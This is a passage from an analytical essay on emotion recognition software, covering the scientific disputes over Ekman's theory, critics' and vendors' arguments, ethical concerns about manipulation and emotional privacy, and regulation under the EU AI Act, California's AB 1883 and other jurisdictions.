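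Still, the comparison with physiognomy fits some products. The program that Choi and colleagues used classified naturally large eyes as fear and eyebrow shape as sadness, so it inferred feelings from anatomy, although nobody had designed it to. Taigusys, the Chinese vendor, sorts pupils into types such as the "falsely earnest". In *Emotional privacy*, a philosophy thesis from Leiden University, Prégent (2026) reports that companies treat emotion scores as signs of lasting traits, including trustworthiness and impatience.

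The definition is also very broad. It seems to cover an alarm that judges from a driver's blinking that he is too tired to drive, because the alarm infers a capability from behaviour. Lawmakers who wanted to keep such alarms would need a narrower definition, perhaps one limited to traits, or to inferences that no one can check.

### How Ekman's categories suited computers

Kate Crawford asks why an industry adopted a theory that psychologists were still disputing, and points to convenience and money. Her essay *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (2021), adapted from her book *Atlas of AI* (2021), traces the theory from a defence grant to commercial software.

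In the mid-1960s Ekman used a large grant from the US Department of Defense research agency now called DARPA for his first studies of universal expressions. In 1971 he and his colleagues published a scoring scheme that linked movements in three regions of the face with six emotions. They picked the movements largely by intuition and checked their ideas "with a mirror and by looking at each other" (quoted in Campolo, *Labels and Emotions*). Other scientists soon found expressions that the scheme did not cover. Ekman and Friesen then turned to anatomy and produced FACS.

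In 1992 Ekman and a group of computer scientists reported to the US National Science Foundation that neural networks might automate the slow work of FACS coding. The group included Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of such networks, and Alex Pentland, who had supervised Picard's doctorate. Campolo describes the report's example of a network that takes the 900 brightness values of a photograph 30 pixels square and outputs 0 for "female" or 1 for "male". After each error a program adjusts the network's weights slightly. The same procedure would work for action units or emotions. The group also asked for a shared database of faces, and within a year the Department of Defense began paying for a collection of facial photographs. Laboratories and companies then built many more collections, often of people posing Ekman's emotion categories.

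Crawford writes that "the theory fit what the tools could do." Campolo explains the fit in more detail. An image classifier performs the same task as the observers in Ekman's experiments, choosing a word for a photograph, so engineers could replace the observers with a network. The theory of constructed emotion offers no such task, because its categories have no fixed appearance and the situation matters as much as the face.

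Campolo also thinks that influence ran in both directions. On his account, machine learning changed the psychology because engineers came to treat a feeling as a signal buried in noise, with social convention as part of the noise. Anyone who thinks this way will expect a machine to detect the true feeling behind a polite smile. On Fridlund's view, politeness is what the smile communicates, so filtering it out would discard the message.

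Crawford also cites the historian Ruth Leys's objection that Ekman's method was circular. Ekman and his colleagues selected from 3,000 photographs those they judged to show "only the pure display of a single affect", and then took agreement about these pictures as evidence that pure displays exist.

A theory can be true even if an army paid for it or it was easy to program, so this history does not settle whether the software works. Crawford has to rely on psychologists such as Barrett for the claim that the inference fails. The history does explain why decades of criticism changed so little in engineering. She notes that many machine-learning papers cite Ekman as though the matter were settled and go straight on to the technical problem. Ekman himself has worried about the commercial use of his ideas. He wrote to technology companies to ask for evidence that their programs worked and received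 no reply.

Crawford returned to the subject in *Nature* in April 2021. According to NDTV, an Indian news outlet, she argued that the pandemic had pushed the technology further into schools and workplaces, and she called for regulation. The technology probably spread because lessons and jobs had moved online, which put pupils and employees in front of a webcam and out of sight of their teachers and managers. The number of schools using 4 Little Trees more than doubled at about that time.

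NDTV offers the polygraph as a precedent. Like emotion recognition, it is used to infer a hidden state, in this case lying, from signals such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. Prégent reports that field studies found it missed many liars, but that police forces still use it and some courts have accepted its results. This suggests that such an instrument can stay in use for a century without anyone settling whether it works.

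### A ban for important decisions

Crawford was also the first listed author of the *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) from the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University. The report asked regulators to ban affect recognition from important decisions about people's lives, such as those on hiring, insurance prices, pain assessment and school performance, and asked companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. The institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) had compared affect recognition with phrenology, the reading of character from the skull, and said that claims for the technology lacked robust evidence.

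The argument has two premises, that the scientific basis is contested and that these decisions affect people's access to opportunities. It does not depend on the software never working. In effect, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to score an applicant's face, and that burden grows with the stakes. The ban would not cover a car that misreads its driver and plays the wrong music.

Pain is the hardest case on the list. Some patients cannot speak, so a hospital may have no better evidence than their faces. Excluding software could then leave only a nurse's judgement of the face, which may also be wrong. Still, the audit by Raina and colleagues gives some support for caution about the software, because the pain network they tested gave different estimates when they changed only skin colour.

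### Invalid, harmful or one-sided

The critics' best-supported claim is that emotion recognition is invalid. Research does not support the use of software to name one person's emotion from a face, a walk or a pulse. There is better evidence for modest uses, such as comparing an audience's reactions to two film clips, or telling pleasant from unpleasant states in someone who has supplied training data. The line above Crawford's essay, that there is "no good evidence" that expressions reveal feelings, overstates the case.

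It is much harder to test whether correct readings harm people, because nobody has observed a reliably accurate system in use. Crawford ends her essay with the examples of job applicants whose faces do not match those of current employees, pupils whom software flags as angry and shoppers it marks as possible thieves. If these people were misread, accurate software would spare them, so the examples mainly show the harm that errors do. Andalibi's surveys and interviews are more relevant, because her participants feared losing their privacy and having to perform cheerfulness all day, which could happen even if the software were accurate. But they were describing fears or short encounters, and the interview samples were small.

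The evidence that the systems serve those who watch comes from who buys them and who sees the results. HireVue's candidates could not see their scores, and in Hangzhou the list of inattentive pupils appeared on a screen near the teacher. Prégent also cites the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon, whose "Mr. Smile" system rates employees' smiles, and a patent of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, for checking regularly that staff "stay positive". She quotes engineers' long-standing concern that people could "conceal their true feelings", which people would have little reason to do if they were using the software for themselves. This concern helps to explain the engineers' interest in bodily signals that are hard to control.

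The claim that affect recognition serves the watcher has exceptions. Microsoft's Seeing AI helps blind people who choose to use it, and the Japanese company SoftBank plans software that would make furious callers sound calmer to operators. Whether a product serves the watcher depends on how people use it, so the claim is not an argument against every use of the technique.

The claim that affect recognition is invalid also seems to conflict with the claim that it gives its users power. If smile scores are mostly noise, a manager who collects them learns almost nothing about morale. But employees who know about the scores will smile more, whatever the scores measure. The subtitle of Real Life's *More Than a Feeling* makes the same point: "Emotion detection doesn't work, but it will try to change your behavior anyway". Both claims can be true, but then the technology gives its users obedience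 rather than knowledge of what people feel.

### Defenders of the science

Ekman and Keltner answer the scientific criticism mostly by pointing out that people in different countries agree about which emotions faces express. Keltner's group adds that its opponents attack a cruder theory than the one the group holds.

This is a fair reply to anyone who says that expressions carry no information. It gives little help to a company whose product labels each video frame with one emotion word, because the newer theory does not support that. Ekman does not defend such products either. According to Scientific American, he regards emotion recognition as a serious threat to privacy and wants it heavily regulated.

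Hume AI fits the newer science more closely. Its founder, Alan Cowen, led the study of six million videos, and Prégent writes that its platform distinguishes more than 20 emotions using the face, voice and body. Cowen has suggested that it could help crisis-line workers notice signs of depression in a caller's voice. Researchers could test that against clinical diagnoses, but agreement among raters about how a voice sounds would not be enough to confirm it.

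Picard begins her defence with the technology's usefulness. In *Affective Computing* she warned against computers that ignore what matters to people and decide by "brittle rules and laws". She and others in the field point to uses that a person chooses or that serve a patient. Prégent lists tools that help doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease, dementia or depression, and others that help people who have difficulty showing or recognising emotions. Saif Mohammad, who studies emotion in language at the National Research Council Canada, takes a middle position. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021), he expects such systems to be of great benefit, for example in public health, but warns that governments could use them to suppress dissidents. He asks researchers to take part in the ethical debate.

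Several of the critics' objections don't apply to medical uses. A doctor can check a suspected case of Parkinson's against the later diagnosis, whereas an employer has nothing to check a worker's "anger" against. Consent also has a technical benefit, because only willing people will supply the ratings needed to calibrate the software to them. The software is therefore most likely to work where its use is easiest to justify.

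But consented use does not justify the products that worry the critics most. A passenger at a ticket barrier has not agreed to have their emotions read, and an applicant who refuses a recorded interview may lose the chance of the job. A patient's consent covers only the purpose the doctor explained, not a later sale of the readings to an insurer.

### Vendors' replies

Vendors sometimes reply that they measure expressions and make no claim about feelings, as Amazon does in its documentation for Rekognition. Crawford quotes Amazon's suggestion that a customer might use the tool for "constructing a timeline of the emotions of an actor". Everyone knows that an actor may not feel what he shows. But a shop that uses the tool on its customers gets the same labels, such as HAPPY or ANGRY, with nothing to remind it that their expressions may not match their feelings.

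A company that only wanted to describe faces could call its outputs "smile" and "lowered brow". Rekognition has a smile field, and AFFDEX 2.0 reports individual movements. Companies use emotion words because buyers want to know about emotions. Aeon's system is meant to judge the "sincerity" of smiles, which is not visible the way their length is. Neurologyca says its Kopernica platform interprets "human emotional and cognitive states with scientific precision". The reply fits Facebook's reaction buttons much better, because users choose the icon themselves and Facebook can count the sad faces under a post without any theory about who is sad.

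Other companies say that newer methods have overcome the old faults, which is partly true. Prégent describes a move from posed photographs to video and sound of people behaving more naturally, and from single emotion words to scales such as valence and arousal. Systems that combine several signals usually do better than those that use one. But the answers counted as correct still come from annotators, self-reports or some stand-in. Prégent cites an argument by Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli that "accuracy" therefore has no clear meaning for face-reading software. That goes too far, because a developer can report how often the output matches what people say they feel, as long as the report makes clear that this is what the figure measures.

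Better performance may also not be good enough for the task. AVATAR is a border kiosk that questions travellers and looks for signs of deception in their eyes, voice and posture. Prégent reports a European trial in which it identified 85 percent of impostors and wrongly flagged 15 percent of honest travellers. If one traveller in 1,000 were an impostor, then among 100,000 people the kiosk would catch 85 of the 100 impostors and flag 14,985 honest travellers, so about one flag in 180 would be correct.

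The border guards in that trial did worse. They caught 67 percent of the impostors and flagged up to 80 percent of the honest travellers, so with the same proportion of impostors, about one flag in 1,200 would be correct. This comparison is the vendors' best argument, because the alternative to a poor machine is often a poor human judge. HireVue made a similar point in 2019, when a spokeswoman told Reuters that its technology helped remove "very significant human bias" from hiring. Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition* reprints her statement.

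To support that claim, HireVue would have had to show that facial scoring chose applicants better or more fairly than interviewers did, but its own figures showed that facial data hardly improved its predictions. A biased program can also affect more hiring decisions than a biased interviewer, because it can reject the same person at every company that uses it. Employers who distrust interviewers' impressions of faces don't need software to read faces, because they can have interviewers score written answers.

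### If the software worked

Prégent thinks unreliability is a weak reason for the critics to reject the technology, because that reason for a ban disappears once a company shows that its system is reliable. In one of the propositions attached to her thesis, she states that the ethical risks come mainly from these systems' "potential future accuracy" and not from their present mistakes.

For now, the critics have a good answer, since a medicines agency can reject a useless drug without also having an argument against useful ones. Better engineering also has limits, because no network could have found unease in the still faces of van Elburg's passengers. But companies can add other signals, so the complaint about invalidity may backfire. If the software fails because it lacks context, the obvious remedy is to collect more of it, such as people's pulse, messages, calendars and perhaps brain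 activity. Prégent cites a warning by Andrew McStay and Lachlan Urquhart that the pursuit of accuracy encourages more invasive methods.

Lydia Farina, a philosopher, has set out one harm that would grow with accuracy. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, gives her argument as numbered premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
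2. Emotions influence how people deliberate about what to do.
3. AI systems can therefore interfere with people's deliberation.
4. The ability to deliberate is what justifies calling someone autonomous.

She concludes that such systems can restrict autonomy. On her account, not all influence is manipulation. A friend who texts to suggest a morning run influences you, but you know why she does it. Iago manipulates Othello because he causes the jealousy with lies and hides his reasons. Careless influence can also be manipulation if it wrongs people by giving them feelings they would not otherwise have had. A likely modern case is a shopping app that detects that a user is lonely and chooses that moment to show her an advertisement without telling her why.

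The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Knowing that someone is lonely does not by itself give anyone the power to change what she feels or does, and people can manipulate others without sensors, as Iago does in *Othello*. Accurate readings would help a manipulator choose when to act and check whether it worked, so they would add to an existing danger. Farina partly accepts this, since she says that her argument also covers present tools where they recognise some emotions. She allows for good uses too, such as warning someone who has trouble controlling an emotion and wants the help.

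*Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (Prégent, 2026) argues that software that reliably inferred people's feelings in real time could do harm even if nobody used it to manipulate others. For example, a man might apologise to a friend while still irritated. He lowers his voice, means to make amends, and expects the irritation to pass. The friend can normally accept this as sincere, because an apology commits the man to a change and is not a report on his present mood. If a device shows the friend the word "irritation", the apology may fail. Similar things could happen to a nurse who hides her worry from a patient, or a teacher who hides frustration from a struggling pupil.

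She concludes that some social goods depend on people being partly unreadable, so accuracy can be a reason for restraint. In her thesis she argues that people have a distinct moral right to "emotional privacy", the ability to manage "how emotionally legible we are to others".

One objection is that customs would adapt, as they have to other technologies. Friends might learn not to mind a display that labels them irritated. Prégent replies that the new custom would not serve the same purpose, because people could no longer commit themselves to forgiveness or patience before they felt it. This seems too strong, since people already forgive relatives whose irritation is obvious to everyone in the room. She also grants that reading hidden feelings might prevent some harm, for example when someone feigns care in order to exploit another person. She would confine such scrutiny to narrow, high-stakes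 settings that already have their own standards of evidence.

Her argument depends less on whether the device is right than on whether people trust it. If the friend believes the display, the apology can fail whether or not the man is irritated. Employers and police who trust today's unreliable products can therefore already do some of this damage. Greater accuracy would make that trust more reasonable, but it would not make it safe. Suppose a future system detected 95 percent of the woman's angry moments and wrongly reported anger in 5 percent of the others. If she were angry a tenth of the time, about one in three of its reports of anger would still be false, and her colleagues would have less reason than now to believe her when she denied being angry.

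## How regulators have weighed the evidence

Lawmakers can restrict affect recognition because it does not work, or because they think employers and the police should not have it even if it does. The European Union gave both kinds of reason for its ban. California's legislature banned some of the same uses without stating either in the law.

### Recital 44

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act bans only a few practices outright, regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses and leaves most other software alone. The ban on emotion inference has applied since February 2, 2025. Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

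EU laws open with numbered recitals, in which lawmakers give their reasons. *Recital 44*, on the European Commission's website, begins with "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems, particularly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even from one occasion to another. The key shortcomings it lists are "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of these systems.

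Recital 44 of the EU AI Act faults emotion recognition systems for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues set for facial expressions in their 2019 review. EU lawmakers named no study, but they seem to have adopted the psychologists' terms. They also applied them more broadly, because the review assessed only facial expressions, whereas the recital covers any biometric data. The criticism holds up well for the pulse and other bodily signals, since Siegel's team found that averages for different emotions nearly coincide.

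The missing criterion is validity. Without it, a vendor could appear to answer all three complaints by measuring reliability and specificity against annotators' labels and testing the software in a dozen countries, even if it never asked the people being analysed how they felt.

Such figures would not exempt a company from the ban, because Article 5(1)(f) contains no test of accuracy. But the Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change the list of prohibited practices, and a company could then cite impressive scores to argue for loosening the ban. Prégent's warning about bans justified by a technology's unreliability applies here.

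The recital makes a second argument, which would hold even if the software improved. Lawmakers pointed to the "imbalance of power in the context of work or education" and the intrusiveness of the systems, and concluded that together these could lead to unfavourable treatment. This argument also explains why the ban covers only workplaces and education. If doubts about the science had been enough, lawmakers would have had to ban the same software in shops and police stations, where it works no better.

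Differences in power alone do not explain where the ban applies either, since a suspect in an interrogation room has less power than almost any employee. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing and border control as well, but the final compromise with national governments left out those two bans.

### What counts as an emotion

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Another recital lists emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses the expression to infer an emotion. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls the scope of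 the definition and the exceptions "not entirely straightforward".

The Commission published guidelines two days after the ban took effect, with examples of which uses it considers banned or allowed. The guidelines do not bind courts.

| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A supermarket uses cameras to track whether its employees are happy | Yes |
| An employer reads emotions during recruitment | Yes |
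| A call centre tracks its operators' anger | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | No, they are not at work |
| A camera detects that a pilot is tired | No, fatigue is a physical state |
| Software infers mood from written text | No, text is not biometric data |

The distinction between a smile and happiness is scientifically sound. It puts the legal boundary at the step where AFFDEX 2.0 turns facial movements into an emotion label. But it leaves a loophole in the ban. An employer who may not use software to infer whether a cashier is happy can apparently still use it to count her smiles, so she would still have to perform cheerfulness for the camera.

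The guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an operator's personal training, as long as the results do not reach the personnel department or affect assessment or promotion. This exception makes sense if the concern is the employer's power, but less sense if the readings are wrong, because the operator would then be learning from incorrect feedback.

Software also has to infer fatigue from a signal, and a driver may blink because of dry air rather than tiredness. The case for treating fatigue differently is that engineers can check the inference by keeping volunteers awake, measuring their reaction times and seeing whether the camera's warnings track the results. Nobody has an equivalent test for anger. Pain fits less well in the legal category of physical states, because the usual check is the patient's own report. Software that reads pain has much the same difficulty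 as software that reads sadness, but the ban doesn't cover it because lawmakers classed pain as physical.

The ban may have a larger gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions intentions but the ban mentions only emotions, so inferring intentions "seems to be left out". If that reading is right, an employer could not use a camera to conclude that a warehouse worker is nervous, but might be able to use it to conclude that he plans to steal. The second conclusion is harder to support, as the American airport program SPOT showed.

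### Exceptions that depend on purpose

Article 5(1)(f) makes an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but does not require that the systems work. If expressions are as unreliable and unspecific as the recital states, they are no better a guide to feeling when the aim is to prevent an accident.

A failed reading may do more damage in safety monitoring than in a sales meeting, where it is unfair to someone. A safety monitor built on the network that van Elburg and colleagues tested would mostly have labelled uneasy passengers "neutral", which a supervisor could take for calm. In a control room, a similar error can leave everyone believing that a struggling operator is coping.

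The Commission's guidelines narrow the exceptions considerably. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use it to justify emotion recognition for preventing theft. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify, nor do systems for detecting burnout or depression among staff. Excluding stress monitoring is consistent with the weak evidence for wristband stress scores.

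EU rules on medical devices already require clinical data, which supplies some of the missing evidence for medical uses, but there is no such requirement for workplace safety uses. An employer who wanted to monitor crane operators for panic ought to show that the alarms predict accidents or near misses better than the crane's own movement data would. A system that met this standard would be a tested accident predictor, and calling its output "panic" would add only the risk that a supervisor takes the word literally.

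### Lighter rules for other uses

Outside work and education, the EU AI Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, keep documentation and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Organisations that use these systems must tell the people exposed to them, except in some lawful police work.

The value of the accuracy requirement depends on whether the developer measures accuracy against annotators' labels or people's own reports of their emotions. Another duty addresses the problem more directly by requiring developers to examine their assumptions about what their training data measure and represent. An auditor applying this duty rigorously could ask a vendor why a stranger's label should count as a record of anger, and it is unclear how the vendor would answer.

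These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them without changing the date of the ban. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

A system that an employer uses for safety has been exempt from the ban since February 2025, but because of the delay, the high-risk duties that should govern it instead begin 34 months later. Until then, the Act does not require the developer to declare the system's accuracy, though data protection law still applies.

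### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on September 30, 2026. It was part of a package of nine bills that unions had campaigned for, and *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they won seven. Johnson quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente. She has a hoarse voice and said she had struggled with software that scores her empathy.

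The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of activity in the brain or other parts of the nervous system). The employers covered include cities, school districts and the University of California.

The law gives no scientific grounds. Its only formal finding is that the subject is a matter of statewide concern, which lawmakers had to state for the law to bind cities with their own charters. The reasoning is in the committee papers. In April 2026 an analyst for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 1883* (2026), described the targets as "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices". But she also wrote that the tools' accuracy "remains an open question" and that they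 are spreading regardless.

The state's labor federation, which sponsored the bill, warned that the data could be unreliable and that software might miss cultural differences in expression. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, argued that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees*, also links the bill to lawmakers' concern about intrusion into private information. A ban based on privacy would still serve its purpose if the software improved, and in that respect California's silence about the science may prove an advantage.

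California's law is wider than the EU's in one respect. It covers any tool that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data. Software that reads frustration in office emails would therefore seem to be covered, whereas the Commission's guidelines leave out text analysis.

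It is narrower in other respects. It protects employees, defined as "a person employed by an employer", which does not obviously include someone in a job interview. An earlier version also protected independent contractors, but business groups objected, and the final text does not mention contractors.

The law does not define "emotional state", so a court may have to decide whether fatigue or stress is one. If an employer uses a wristband that estimates stress from the pulse, the device probably does not collect neural data, because the definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, and blood flow is non-neural. Whether the employer has broken the law then depends on whether stress is an emotion or a bodily condition, which researchers who study these wristbands have not settled either.

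The safety clause is the least clear part. In the April version, employers could use surveillance tools for safety only if the tools did not infer emotions or collect neural data. The law as enacted allows a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The last condition may apply to safety tools too, which would leave the April rule for them unchanged, or safety may be a separate permission that overrides the ban. HR Dive's summary of the law fits the second reading.

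The committee's example was the SmartCap, which uses a headband to record brain activity and warns miners and others in dangerous jobs when they are getting tired. Because it collects neural data, the April wording would have ruled it out, but the enacted wording may allow it. Its maker advertises that the customer owns the data and can customise the reports, so an employer could buy the cap for safety and end up with a record of who had been inattentive. Under either reading of the enacted wording, the law does not require evidence that the cap detects fatigue.

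A separate exemption covers the development of aircraft and of products for defence, national security or space, but only where a federal law, regulation or binding contract makes the surveillance tool reasonably necessary.

Employers face a penalty of up to $500 per violation, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. For a call centre that scored 200 employees, the maximum would be $100,000 if each employee counted as one violation, and $5.2 million a year if each employee counted as one violation per week. The state Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the author removed workers' right to sue from the bill, although a leftover clause still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty.

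AB 1883 doesn't specify a start date. The California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) explains that a bill without one takes effect on the following January 1, so AB 1883 begins on January 1, 2027, and no one has yet enforced it.

### A British warning, an Illinois consent rule and a Hungarian fine

The most sceptical official statement came from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. In October 2022 it warned organisations against "emotion analysis" based on signals such as facial movements, gait, heartbeat and skin moisture. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said of the technologies, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He added that the office had yet to see one that met data protection requirements. The warning covers every setting, including the shops and stations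 that the EU's ban leaves out, but it is not binding. To act against a company that ignores it, the office would have to show that the company's particular use is unlawful.

Illinois instead regulates HireVue-style interviews through disclosure and consent. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to tell applicants that AI will analyse their video, explain how it works and which characteristics it uses, and get their consent. Applicants can also have the video deleted. The act sets no standard of validity, so an employer that meets these requirements may still reject people on the basis of meaningless facial scores. An honest explanation would also be hard to write, because the employer would have to say how a facial movement such as a lowered brow relates to job performance.

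Since August 2025, authorities in the EU have been able to fine companies for breaching the AI Act's bans. The best-known European penalty for emotion recognition came earlier, under data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority announced a fine of 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, against Budapest Bank. The bank had used software on recordings of calls to estimate which callers were unhappy and decide whom to ring back, without properly telling customers.

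The authority could fine Budapest Bank without establishing whether the software had correctly identified unhappy callers. That made the case easier to bring, but the fine gives other companies no guidance on how accurate such software has to be. Article 5(1)(f) would not have covered the bank's customers, because they were outside the workplace.
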